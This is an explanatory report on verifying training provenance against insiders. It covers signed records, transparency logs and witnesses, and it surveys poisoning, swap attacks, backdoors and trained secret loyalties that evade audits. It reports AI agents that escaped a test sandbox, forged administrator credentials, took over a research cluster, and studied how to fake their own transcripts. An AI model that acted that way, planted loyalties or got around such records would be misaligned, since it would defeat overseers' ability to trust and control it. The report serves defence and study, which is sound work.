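# Proving inside an AI company that a deployed model came from its declared training run

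## What must a developer prove about a checkpoint?

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a company produces by running a training program for weeks or months on thousands of processors. Before the run starts, someone at the company normally approves a plan that specifies the data, code and settings. When the run ends, staff test the model and deploy it. The model's provenance is the history that connects the approved plan to the deployed model, and nobody can determine it from the weights. If an employee alters some of the weights, the file still loads, runs and mostly behaves as before.

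Companies have begun to treat this as a problem to solve internally. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as it stood in October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for central records of all the company's critical AI development. One stated reason is to make sure that insiders, attackers or the AI models themselves have not manipulated training.

### Integrity, confidentiality and safety

Security engineers call the property at stake integrity, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. It is separate from confidentiality, which means that weights and data have not leaked. An employee who edits the weights in place breaks integrity without leaking anything, while a thief who only copies them breaks confidentiality without changing the model. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights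 against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent for tampering and think the problem has had too little attention.

California SB 53 (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". It does not require them to show that a particular model has not been tampered with.

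Proving that a checkpoint came from its declared training run does not prove that it is safe. A model trained exactly as declared can still behave badly if the approved data taught it something no reviewer noticed. An integrity failure can also be harmless. When Anthropic started signing the stream of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) inside its own systems, it caught one integrity glitch, which it describes as extremely rare and benign.

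### A run as a chain of updates

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of data, measures how far the model's predictions miss, and nudges the weights to shrink the error. The optimiser, the part of the program that sizes the nudges, keeps running averages of its own from earlier steps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write an update as a function of the current weights θ, the optimiser's internal values s and the data batch d. With the random seed r written out as a separate input, it reads:

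(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ, rᵢ)

The seed is the short number from which a computer generates all its "random" choices, such as how to shuffle the data. A training run's recipe consists of the starting weights, the data and its order, the code, the settings and the seeds, which together determine the final weights. The declared run is the one whose recipe the company approved and recorded. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what to record, including dataset versions and sampling rules, training scripts, library versions, optimiser settings, and the type of processor with its driver version.

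The list includes the processor because f is a fixed function only under controlled conditions. Computers round as they add, so summing the same numbers in another order can change the last digits, and these small differences grow over thousands of updates. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, treat this as irreducible hardware noise and say that no two runs end in exactly the same weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the record made at the time of training is the only authoritative account of a checkpoint's origin, since nobody can reproduce the checkpoint by rerunning the job. That seems too strong as a general rule, because Liu and Sharma save the compiled program for each update and replay sampled updates exactly, on models of up to 2 billion parameters, though a company has to arrange for this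 before training starts.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run. A full training state also includes the optimiser's values, which are needed to compute the next update correctly. For example, a hypothetical run trains 70 billion parameters over 20,000 updates and saves a full state every 100 updates. This divides the run into 200 segments, each covering the updates between two consecutive saved states. At two bytes per weight, the final weights take up 140 gigabytes. If a full state needs twelve bytes per parameter (four for the weight and four for each of two optimiser averages), it takes up 840 gigabytes, and 200 full states take up 168 terabytes.

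### Hashes, commitments, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any file, whether one page of text or an 840-gigabyte training state, into 256 bits, and changing a single weight produces an unrelated hash. NIST, the US standards agency, asks that it not be feasible to find an input that matches a given hash, or to find any two inputs that share a hash. The second requirement matters when the suspect is an employee. An outsider who tampers with a finished file has to match its existing hash, but an employee who prepares the file can work on two versions beforehand. If the hash function is weak, the employee could submit a harmless version for approval and then use the other version, which has the same hash.

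A commitment is a published value that ties its maker to some data without showing the data. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, explain that it must reveal nothing about the data (hiding) and that its maker must be unable to open it later to different data (binding). Commitments are useful here mainly because they can be made before training. Choi and colleagues point out that someone can easily fake the history of a finished model by declaring that the run began at the final weights, which leaves no training to explain. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that developers generate starting weights from a known random-number generator and a short seed, which leaves very little room to choose convenient ones. Committing to the data order and seeds before training leaves even less.

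Only the holder of a secret key can make a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, signatures protect authenticity and integrity and stop signers from later denying that they signed, but they do not keep anything secret. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a statement is true, because an administrator with access to the signing key can sign a false claim.

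An attestation is a signed statement that a given piece of software or step of a process ran on given inputs and produced given outputs. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, the attestation includes the hash of the output file, so nobody can reattach it to another file. In the RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet specification, an attester produces evidence, a verifier evaluates it, and a relying party acts on the result. In an AI company, the attester might be the training cluster, the verifier an audit team, and the relying party the board.

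Research on training mostly uses the simpler pair of a prover, who produces the evidence, and a verifier, who checks it. Choi and colleagues require the verifier to accept an honest account with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and to reject, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, any false account that an adversary could feasibly compute. The error rates δ₁ and δ₂ must both be far below one half. Cryptographers call these two requirements completeness and soundness.

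### Four links

The sentence "this model came from its declared run" packs together four claims:

1. Approval: the company approved the recipe.
2. Execution: the run followed the recipe.
3. Storage: the checkpoint in storage is the run's output.
4. Serving: the model that answers users is that checkpoint.

Balan and colleagues argue that anyone verifying an AI pipeline has to check each process and confirm that its inputs are the outputs of the process before it. In 2025 they knew of no one who had done this for a whole pipeline. Any one of the four claims can fail while the other three hold.

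An engineer could add 250 documents to a dataset after the safety team approves it but before anyone hashes it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. If the training run follows its recipe exactly, and staff store and serve the right file, every later check passes, because each one compares against a recipe that the safety team never saw.

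In a failure of execution, an administrator might pause the example run after update 12,000, apply fifty updates on other data, and let the job continue. The recipe on file would still be the approved one, and users would still get the final checkpoint that the cluster produced, but one segment in 200 would not match its description.

Whether a training run followed its approved recipe depends on what counts as the recipe, and cryptographic evidence can only compare a run with a recipe precise enough to execute. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of training episodes, the program that scores the model's answers also had access to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The same error had gone unnoticed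 in two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The run departed from the recipe if the recipe was a plan that kept the reasoning from the scorer. But if the recipe was the code, including the faulty scorer, the run followed it exactly, and a perfect rerun would have reproduced the mistake.

Storage fails when, after the run ends cleanly, an employee fine-tunes a copy of the final weights for an hour and saves it under the original name before anyone has hashed the original. The company's model registry then hashes and signs the altered file. This is a swap attack, which replaces an approved component with an altered one. Banerjee notes in a post on the same subject that swapping in poisoned weights bypasses every defence that works on the training data.

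Serving can fail in the same way if a server loads some other file, but it can also fail with the right weights in place. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, so that Grok would ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that a co-founder said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. In May someone got around the company's code review and altered the prompt again, and according to Newsday xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing it without review. xAI said both changes were to the prompt, so comparing weight hashes would not have detected either one. A useful claim about serving has to cover the prompt and whatever else shapes the answers. For the weights themselves, Anthropic reported in October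 2026 that it had built a prototype that runs on live traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights.

### When the checker works for the same company

Researchers first posed the problem for parties with good reason to distrust each other. Proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme, was meant for developers defending their ownership of a model. Shavit wrote about enforcing rules on large training runs, and Choi and colleagues had regulators and rival states in mind. In these cases, the verifier treats the whole company as one adversary. Because the company also has secrets to keep from the verifier, researchers became interested in zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

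Much of that difficulty goes away inside one company. An internal auditor can often see the weights, the data and the code. Choi and colleagues assume this kind of access, which is easier to arrange between departments than between governments. The auditor needs commitments to be binding but can usually do without hiding. Most of the staff are also on the auditor's side. Management can tell the training team to fix the data order, log the seeds and keep the saved states, whereas a regulator would have to compel the company to do so.

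It becomes harder to know where the evidence came from. Suppose the suspect administers the storage system, the log server and the service that signs releases. This person alters a checkpoint, computes its new hash, edits the log entry to match and has the service sign it. The auditor recomputes the hash, checks the signature and compares the log. Every check passes because the suspect controlled all the records being compared. Senior leaders can have a similar effect without any technical access. Banerjee and Aarne note that they often have authority to override security controls and may influence internal reviews.

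Insiders also have resources that some early schemes did not account for. Proof-of-learning was meant to stop forgers who use less computing power than an honest run needs. An employee who can schedule jobs on the company's cluster may not face that limit, so the stricter goals from 2023 fit better. Choi and colleagues want protection against any feasible forgery, and Shavit wants the verifier to accept only the original history of the weights, or one very close to it. Liu and Sharma come closer to the internal case by considering an adversary who controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and who may collude with the software that produces the evidence. Their practical system still assumes that this adversary cannot forge or modify one obfuscated program running alongside the training job. That assumption seems reasonable for a researcher submitting to a leaderboard,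 which is the use they propose, but less so for whoever administers the machine.

### Four sources of evidence

With signed records, each step from data preparation to release produces an attestation listing the hashes of its inputs and outputs, so a verifier can trace the served file back to the approved recipe. With enclaves, training runs in a hardware-isolated environment that other software on the machine cannot read or change, and the processor signs a report of which software it loaded there. With replay, which *SciCheck* (2026) traces to proof-of-learning, the training team keeps saved states and a record of the data used between them. A verifier then reruns some of the training between saved states and checks whether it reaches the next saved state. With proofs of training, the trainer produces a cryptographic proof that each update was computed correctly on committed data and weights.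 *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that such proofs can be folded into a single certificate for the whole run.

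## Which insiders could alter a model, and where?

Employees handle all four sources of evidence. They write the records, run the machines that contain the enclaves, store the saved states and operate the software that generates proofs. How reliable the evidence is depends on who the attacker is and what they can access. An insider here is anyone with legitimate access who could alter a model, and at a large developer insiders fall into roughly five classes. Companies divide these roles differently, and in a small team one person may hold several.

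| Insider | Data and code | Running jobs and stored checkpoints | Hardware | Approvals and keys | Links this insider can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe author | Writes both | Starts and stops own jobs; can often overwrite the project's checkpoints | No access | Proposes recipes, reviews colleagues' changes, signs own work | Approval and execution; storage if the team can write to the checkpoint folder |
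| System administrator | Can change files on any machine they manage | Full control | Remote control only | No say in approvals, but can often reach signing keys | Execution, storage and serving |
| Data-centre technician | No direct access | No access through software | Handles processors, drives and cables | No say in approvals; can reach the chips that hold hardware keys | Execution, storage and serving, given special skill |
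| Executive | Rarely touches either, but can order changes | Can order changes | Can authorise access | Grants approvals and exceptions; may decide who holds keys | Approval directly; the rest through staff |
| AI agent with staff-level access | Writes both | Starts, watches and edits jobs within its account's permissions | No access | May review code; can use any key its account can reach | Approval, execution and storage; serving if it has deployment tools |

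Recipe authors choose the data and write the code, so they can plant a behaviour in the dataset before review without breaking into anything. Approval then makes it part of the recipe. An author can also get one settings file approved and launch the job with another, so that the run doesn't follow the approved recipe. Comparing the hashes of the two files exposes the switch, as long as someone other than the author computes them.

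System administrators may know little about training a hidden behaviour into a model, but they can alter nearly anything that software stores, including the logs of their own actions. They can't easily change a training recipe without being detected if the safety team has recorded its hash where administrators can't alter it. Approval is therefore the easiest step to protect against administrators, and protecting it requires storing only one 256-bit hash.

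A data-centre technician might have no account on the cluster and not know which of several thousand machines holds a given part of the model. But technicians can physically access the hardware that enclaves rely on for isolation. They could also remove a drive and return it with different contents, though if the company encrypts its drives and keeps the keys elsewhere, this will only corrupt the files.

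An executive who never logs in to the cluster can still tell an engineer to make a change, or can grant an exception to the rule that would have stopped it. With willing staff, executives can break all four links. An author and an administrator working together can also break all four, without an executive.

AI agents have become insiders only recently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and can give them well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People at the company still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents do well at checking training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A company that relies on agents to watch its training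 runs is using one class of insider to do part of the verifier's job. If an agent works under the account of the employee who started it, nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted.

### How likely an attack is

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider nation-states the most likely attackers and rate insiders as moderately likely. Insiders already have access and know where the monitoring has gaps. They may act for a foreign intelligence service, for an ideology or out of a personal grievance. The prospect of prosecution keeps their rating from being higher. The ratings are judgements, since hardly any attacks are on record. The two categories of attacker also overlap, because a government that wants to alter a model may find it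 easiest to recruit someone inside the company.

Insiders matter most in post-training. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of mostly public text, then shape its behaviour with smaller, mostly private datasets. An outsider can post poisoned text online, but can't control whether it survives the company's filters or has the intended effect. Poisoning the private data usually requires an insider, who can also read the filtering code and write examples that pass it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet the private data less carefully because they expect poison to come from the internet. They also note that where a company trains on its users' feedback, a group of users could poison the data from outside by steadily rewarding bad answers.

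Careful reading of the data may not catch poisoned samples. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, which Banerjee and Aarne cite, a language model judge failed to filter them out even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what the poisoned model would do.

Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude edits to the weights than about swap attacks, in which an attacker replaces the weights with a poisoned version. Crude edits are easier to detect. Weights set to zero can be found by inspection, and random noise raises the model's error well above the errors that developers log at each checkpoint. A swap attack avoids both problems because the attacker has time to test that the poisoned version looks normal before putting it in place. Banerjee and Aarne propose signing checkpoints and verifying provenance at every stage. This is much harder during training, because the weights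 change with each update and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. An attacker can also swap other components, such as the program that filters training data, or a system prompt, which could carry the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

Swaps also suit insiders because they need no approval and leave the dataset, code and training logs as reviewers last saw them.

Ordinary checks are weaker against executives, who can override controls, influence reviews and explain unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to tamper to grow if one company's systems suddenly become far more capable, since a chief executive could then use a loyal model to shape policy or public debate. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. Volkswagen seems the closest match because its cars ran software that fully controlled emissions only during official tests, which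 is roughly how a backdoored model behaves. Theranos and Enron were frauds on investors, so they are evidence that leaders can mislead a board for years but not of much about tampering.

Junior researchers pose a different risk because they work directly on the training pipeline and fewer people notice what they do. An executive who wanted to alter a model used to need one of them as an accomplice, who could refuse or report the request. An executive who can give the job to an AI agent may not face that obstacle, unless the agent refuses or someone else reads its instructions.

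### Secret loyalties

The most ambitious change an insider could make to a model is to plant a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The paper calls this actor the principal, and its examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. A loyalty can be narrow, where the model takes a fixed action in particular circumstances, or broad, where it looks for opportunities in every conversation and chooses its own methods.

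According to the position paper, researchers can train openly available models to have loyalties that audits miss when they rely only on the model's answers. The paper also describes a deployed frontier model, Grok 4, which in July 2025 systematically looked up Elon Musk's stated opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If a secret loyalty has to be deliberate, Grok 4 is not a proven case, but it does show that a model that defers to its owner can reach the public.

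In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a secret loyalty to one politician into versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some of these, a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act. In the others, either the extreme views were missing or a different politician would benefit, and the model refused. After training, the loyalty activated in about 70% of new conversations where it should have, in at most 2.5% of those without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those with the wrong politician.

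Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five questioning techniques and an automated auditing agent, giving the auditors different amounts of information. Auditors who did not know the politician's name never detected the loyalty with the five techniques, even when they knew what kind of conversation activated it. The automated agent did no better. When auditors knew the name, simply asking the model worked best, succeeding in 17% of attempts on the 7-billion-parameter version.

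These auditors could see only the model's answers. An internal auditor can usually also examine the weights and the activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple classifiers trained on activations caught backdoored models, although nobody knows whether such classifiers would catch models trained to evade them. Their result is therefore somewhat less worrying for an internal auditor than for an outside one.

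Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, rated how concerning 100 random conversations from each training set looked. The poisoned examples stood out even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though the ratings became less precise as that share fell. This is the experiment's most useful finding for a company with access to its own data, but it helps only if the run used the data that was inspected. The inspection is irrelevant if a recipe author edits the dataset afterwards or an administrator swaps in a fine-tuned copy of the model.

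The logged error would not reveal such a copy either. Lamerton and Roger trained their models to stay close to the original on ordinary conversations, and the models' word probabilities diverged from the original's by less than 0.006 nats, where zero means identical. A check that catches random noise in the weights would probably miss a change this small.

Nobody has yet built a broad loyalty, in which the model judges for itself when and how to help its principal. The agenda accompanying the position paper lists this as an open question, along with which ways of planting a loyalty are practical, whether existing backdoor detectors work on loyalties at all, and whether a developer could remove a loyalty without knowing what activates it.

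### Reasons to think the threat is limited

Planting a loyalty seems much harder than planting a simple backdoor. In Lamerton and Roger's comparison, a backdoor with a fixed trigger activated nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 training samples. When they diluted the loyalty data with ordinary conversations, the model saw poisoned samples about 48,000 times in each run, and the loyalty activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of the cases where it should have. At the lowest concentration, those 48,000 poisoned samples were among roughly 1.5 million. An insider would have to generate all of these and get them past colleagues who look at the data.

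A careless attacker may also train a model to support more politicians than intended. One version, trained without the conversations in which it should refuse, encouraged users on behalf of the wrong politician in 19% of cases, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one. A model like this has learned to favour a political camp, which testers are more likely to notice. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne thought that models still lacked the awareness and ability to scheme for someone across many situations, but expected this to change soon.

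Later training might remove a loyalty that an attacker plants early, though Lamerton and Roger cite an experiment in which backdoors survived safety training. If an insider swaps the final weights, no later training follows that could remove the loyalty.

Insiders also have little money to gain from altering a model. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of likely attackers because stealing weights or holding data to ransom pays better and takes less skill. The same presumably applies to an employee who wants money, which leaves a smaller group with political motives, grievances or foreign handlers.

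Anyone in that group risks prison and a civil suit, but the law is clearest for the spies, because the US Economic Espionage Act applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested it on an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them. Deterrence also requires a fair chance of getting caught. Deterrence means little to an AI agent, for which Banerjee and Aarne list the consequences as retraining, modification or decommissioning.

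Together, these are decent reasons to doubt that a deployed model today has a broad secret loyalty. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that it has a simple backdoor or an edited prompt, since neither takes much data or skill.

### Documented cases

The clearest case of an insider interfering with training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024, it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research project's training jobs. The public learned of the incident through rumours on Chinese social media of damage to more than 8,000 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its commercial products or large language models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the company was suing the former intern for 8 million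 yuan (about $1.1 million) and accusing him of tampering with code.

According to ByteDance, this was sabotage by someone in a recipe author's position, and it broke the execution link. It is the only one of these cases that reached the training process, so any weights those jobs produced did not come from the team's declared run. Nobody has alleged that he planted a hidden behaviour.

The two changes at xAI in 2025 were to Grok's prompt, not its weights. Users found the February instruction because Grok repeated it when showing its reasoning, and the company reversed the change after they complained. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Users again noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make Grok give a specific answer on a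 political topic. The company did not name the person, but promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Both xAI changes came to light because they were clumsy. If the May edit had applied only to certain users, or had changed answers only slightly, it might have lasted much longer. No company has reported finding a secret loyalty that an employee trained into a deployed model, but one trained in competently would also be hard to find. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

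Insiders can be AI agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents in a test of hacking ability escaped their isolation, broke into another company's systems and then attacked OpenAI's own network. No human directed them. They obtained a signing key from an internal server that distributes software packages, used it to forge administrator credentials, and gained full control of a research cluster that supported the virtual machines in which agents work.

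A security alert about unusual use of credentials exposed the intrusion that same day. The warning could have come earlier. In late May, one team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what was going on.

The intrusion that OpenAI describes involved credentials and machines, not weights. The agents were trying to pass a test, and none is known to have tried to alter a model. Still, the episode makes part of Banerjee and Aarne's assessment outdated. They held that models probably lacked the intelligence and agency to tamper with a successor's training, but agents that can take over a research cluster have at least some of the skills to do so. The forged credentials also matter for signed records, because a signature made with the stolen key would have appeared valid to anyone who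 checked it.

Outsiders have examined only part of what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, covered the attack on the other company but not the break-in at OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Many of them also studied how to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of their own work because they wrongly believed the program scoring the test would read them. They built working prototypes for faking some entries.

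## What do signed records and logs prove?

The agents that METR investigated practised faking the records of their own work. A company that relies on records to trace a model therefore needs to know who can write them and who can remove them. Software companies have worked on this problem for years to show that a program came from reviewed source code, and most of their tools also work for training jobs.

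### Recording one training job

Suppose a company runs a training job that produces 140 gigabytes of weights. Before the job starts, the training platform (the software that schedules jobs on the cluster) hashes every input: the starting weights, the dataset, the code and the settings. If the dataset has many files, the platform lists each file and its hash in a manifest, then hashes the manifest. The platform runs the job and hashes the final weights. It then writes a statement linking the output hash to the input hashes, signs it, and sends it to a log, which returns a proof that the log contains the entry.

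The statement usually follows in-toto, an open format for recording the steps that produce a piece of software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which gives the name and hash of the output, and a predicate, which holds the claims about it. Here the predicate would list the platform, the recipe and the hashes of the inputs. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that in-toto also lets the owner of a pipeline specify the order of the steps and who may carry out each one.

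A later job, such as fine-tuning, lists those final weights among its inputs. A verifier can start from the served file, find the statement whose subject has the same hash, look up its inputs, and repeat until it reaches the approved recipe. At each step it also checks that a trusted platform signed the statement and that the recorded settings match the expected ones. An administrator who can edit the list of expected settings can make the wrong recipe pass, so changes to that list should require a second person's approval.

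Sigstore, a free set of signing tools, avoids the trouble of storing and replacing long-lived signing keys by tying each signature to an identity. An employee or an automated job logs in through the company's identity provider, receives a short-lived certificate and signs with it. Sigstore records the event in a log called Rekor. The identity provider becomes a target, because an administrator who controls it can obtain a certificate in a colleague's name.

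The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a project that applies these tools to model files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the software lists each file of a model with its hash and signs the list. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version in April 2025, and according to Sigstore, NVIDIA's model catalogue adopted model signing that July. Google (2025) argues that signing a model during training and checking it before every use would prevent most tampering in between, assuming that the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised". An insider may well break that assumption. The signature protects the storage link because it shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but Sharif notes that it doesn't cover where the training data came from.

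### Who can forge the record

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how hard these records are to forge. It covers software builds, but its levels can also apply to training jobs, which likewise turn approved inputs into a file. At level 1 a record exists, but anyone can forge it. At level 2 a shared platform, not the employee's own machine, generates and signs the record. Getting around this takes a deliberate attack, though the attack may be easy. SLSA's summary of the levels, *Build*, therefore presents level 2 partly as a deterrent to people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

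Level 3 is meant to resist forgery by the employee who starts the job. The platform keeps its signing key where the job's code can't reach it and stops jobs from interfering with each other. It also fills in or checks every required field of the record except the hash of the output, which the job may report. To forge anything else, the employee would have to find and exploit a flaw in the platform.

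SLSA level 3 prevents tampering by insiders who use the platform, but it does not cover a malicious insider who compromises the platform itself. The full specification states this limit, but the summary omits it. Administrators can run any code on the platform, read its secret keys and log in to machines during a job. SLSA advises companies to reject a platform's records unless they trust its safeguards against administrators, such as two-person approval and audit logs.

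Companies would have to adapt level 3 for training. It requires a complete list of the settings and inputs that a user can choose when starting a job, but only a best effort at listing dependencies, the other files that the job fetches. A company that classed its dataset as a dependency could reach level 3 with some of the data missing from the record. Companies should therefore require the platform to list the hash of the dataset manifest as an input.

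A software build usually finishes within hours, but a training run can last for weeks, and engineers may have to log in to repair it. At level 3 the record has to include what they did, so the run no longer matches the expected recipe and the result fails verification. Someone would have to approve each repair and add it to the recipe. This is tedious but probably right, since an engineer could also use a repair session to alter the run.

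### Keeping the record from changing

A signature on one record doesn't show whether other records are missing. In a draft internet specification for logs that a party keeps of its own actions, Mih (2026) points out that the party can delete signed records, reorder them or create them later without anyone noticing.

An older remedy is write-once storage, which prevents users from overwriting or deleting a file until a set date. It works well against employees who only have an account on the storage system, but less well against the system's administrators, who may be able to replace the disks or direct readers to another copy.

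A transparency log lets readers check the history themselves. The log software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. A change to any entry changes the root. The operator signs the new root each time the log grows.

Suppose a log has eight entries and a verifier wants to confirm that the third is among them. The verifier hashes the third entry and combines the result with the hash of the fourth. It combines that result with the hash that covers entries one and two, and then with the hash that covers entries five to eight. If the final result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. The operator supplies the three hashes that the verifier combines with its own, and these are called an inclusion proof. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log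 with about a million entries (2²⁰) has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Say the log had four entries when an auditor last looked, and now has six. The auditor still has the old root, which covers those four. The operator sends one new hash that covers entries five and six, and the auditor combines it with the old root. The result will equal the new root only if the operator hasn't changed or removed any of the first four entries. The same method works for other log sizes, though most need a few more hashes.

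These proofs are useful only if someone monitors the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) recommends that software maintainers monitor logs for new entries under their own names, so they quickly learn if someone else is signing as them. In an AI company, the safety team could get an alert whenever a statement about a production model appears in the log. This would also expose the administrator who obtains a certificate in a colleague's name, provided the colleague reads the alert.

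Verifiers also have to require a valid log entry, and their software may not check for one correctly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) describes a flaw in Cosign, a Sigstore tool for signing and verification. An attacker could craft a file of evidence that passed verification even though its log entry was unrelated to the item being verified. An insider could use this flaw to get a signature accepted without leaving a matching log entry.

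### Showing different logs to different readers

The operator of a log can cheat without breaking any of this mathematics by keeping two logs. Both start with the same entries, but then one lists the hash of the approved checkpoint and the other lists the hash of an altered one. The operator shows one log to the auditors and the other to the servers that load the model, which security engineers call a split view. Each log grows consistently, so checking either one alone reveals nothing wrong, and the difference is found only if the auditors' root is compared with the servers' root. If one team administers both the log and the network, it could also interfere with that comparison.

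Witnesses make the comparison for everyone. A witness is an outside party that countersigns a log's root if the new log extends the one it last signed. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the steps:

1. The log sends its new signed root, the size of the log that the witness last saw, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and confirms that the stated size matches its own records.
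3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, the root has to be the same as before.
4. It saves the new root and returns its own signature with the time.

If a consistency proof fails, the witness refuses to sign and may keep the request as evidence of misconduct. This protects readers who accept only countersigned roots, as long as enough witnesses are honest.

Requiring signatures from any two of three witnesses is not enough, because one dishonest witness can sign two versions of the log. If each honest witness sees a different version, both versions get two signatures. Möller calculated that a policy must require signatures from more than two thirds of the witnesses to withstand both split views and witnesses who refuse to sign. The smallest arrangement that tolerates one dishonest witness is therefore three out of four. In a larger example from Möller, quoted in a reply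 by Rasmus (2025), readers accept any eight signatures. An attacker who controls the log and one witness shows each version to a different group of seven honest witnesses and gets eight signatures on both.

Google's April 2025 claim that Sigstore's public log makes split views impossible seems too strong. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the announcement of a redesigned log, still listed built-in witnessing as a feature to add soon. Sigstore turned it on in a release that November, but has since said that its public service will keep the older version of the log as the default for the foreseeable future.

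A company could run its own log and still use outside witnesses. The witnesses receive only the log's size and some hashes, so they learn roughly how many entries the company makes but nothing about its models. Few witnesses are available so far. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 dedicated devices held by trusted custodians, with one operator responsible for all of the devices. The company's own departments could also serve as witnesses, but an executive might have authority over all of them.

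Witnesses neither check whether entries are true nor keep copies of the statements. The newer version of Rekor doesn't keep copies either, so the company has to store them itself. If someone destroys a statement, the log still holds its fingerprint, which proves that the statement existed but doesn't reveal its contents. Write-once storage makes statements harder to destroy, and the log shows whether anyone has changed them.

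### Two designs for AI pipelines

Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues built at Intel Labs, combines these parts. A program runs beside each stage of the pipeline, from data processing to deployment, and hashes the stage's inputs and outputs. The stage runs in an enclave, and the program signs its record with a key generated there. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, which links the stages into a chain. When a later stage receives a model, a verifier checks who signed the record, whether the hash is right, and whether the recorded operations ran as expected. It then follows the chain back as far as the company's policy requires.

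The Intel team built a prototype on Kubeflow, a system for managing machine-learning jobs, with an extended version of Rekor as the log. They tested it by fine-tuning two fairly small language models, BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because of generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, though storing earlier results cut it by up to half. The team calls these tests preliminary and gives no detailed measurements.

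The 8% figure is weak evidence about a run on thousands of processors. Spoczynski and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work, and say that support for attesting graphics processors, which do most of the computing in large runs, was still a problem. They also assume that the log operator and the verifiers are honest. That assumption suits their main case, in which a customer rents computers from a cloud provider it doesn't trust. But in a company that runs its own cluster, the suspect may be operating the log. For convenience, the prototype also puts the verifier in the same program that collects the evidence, so anyone who took over that program could falsify both the evidence and the verification result.

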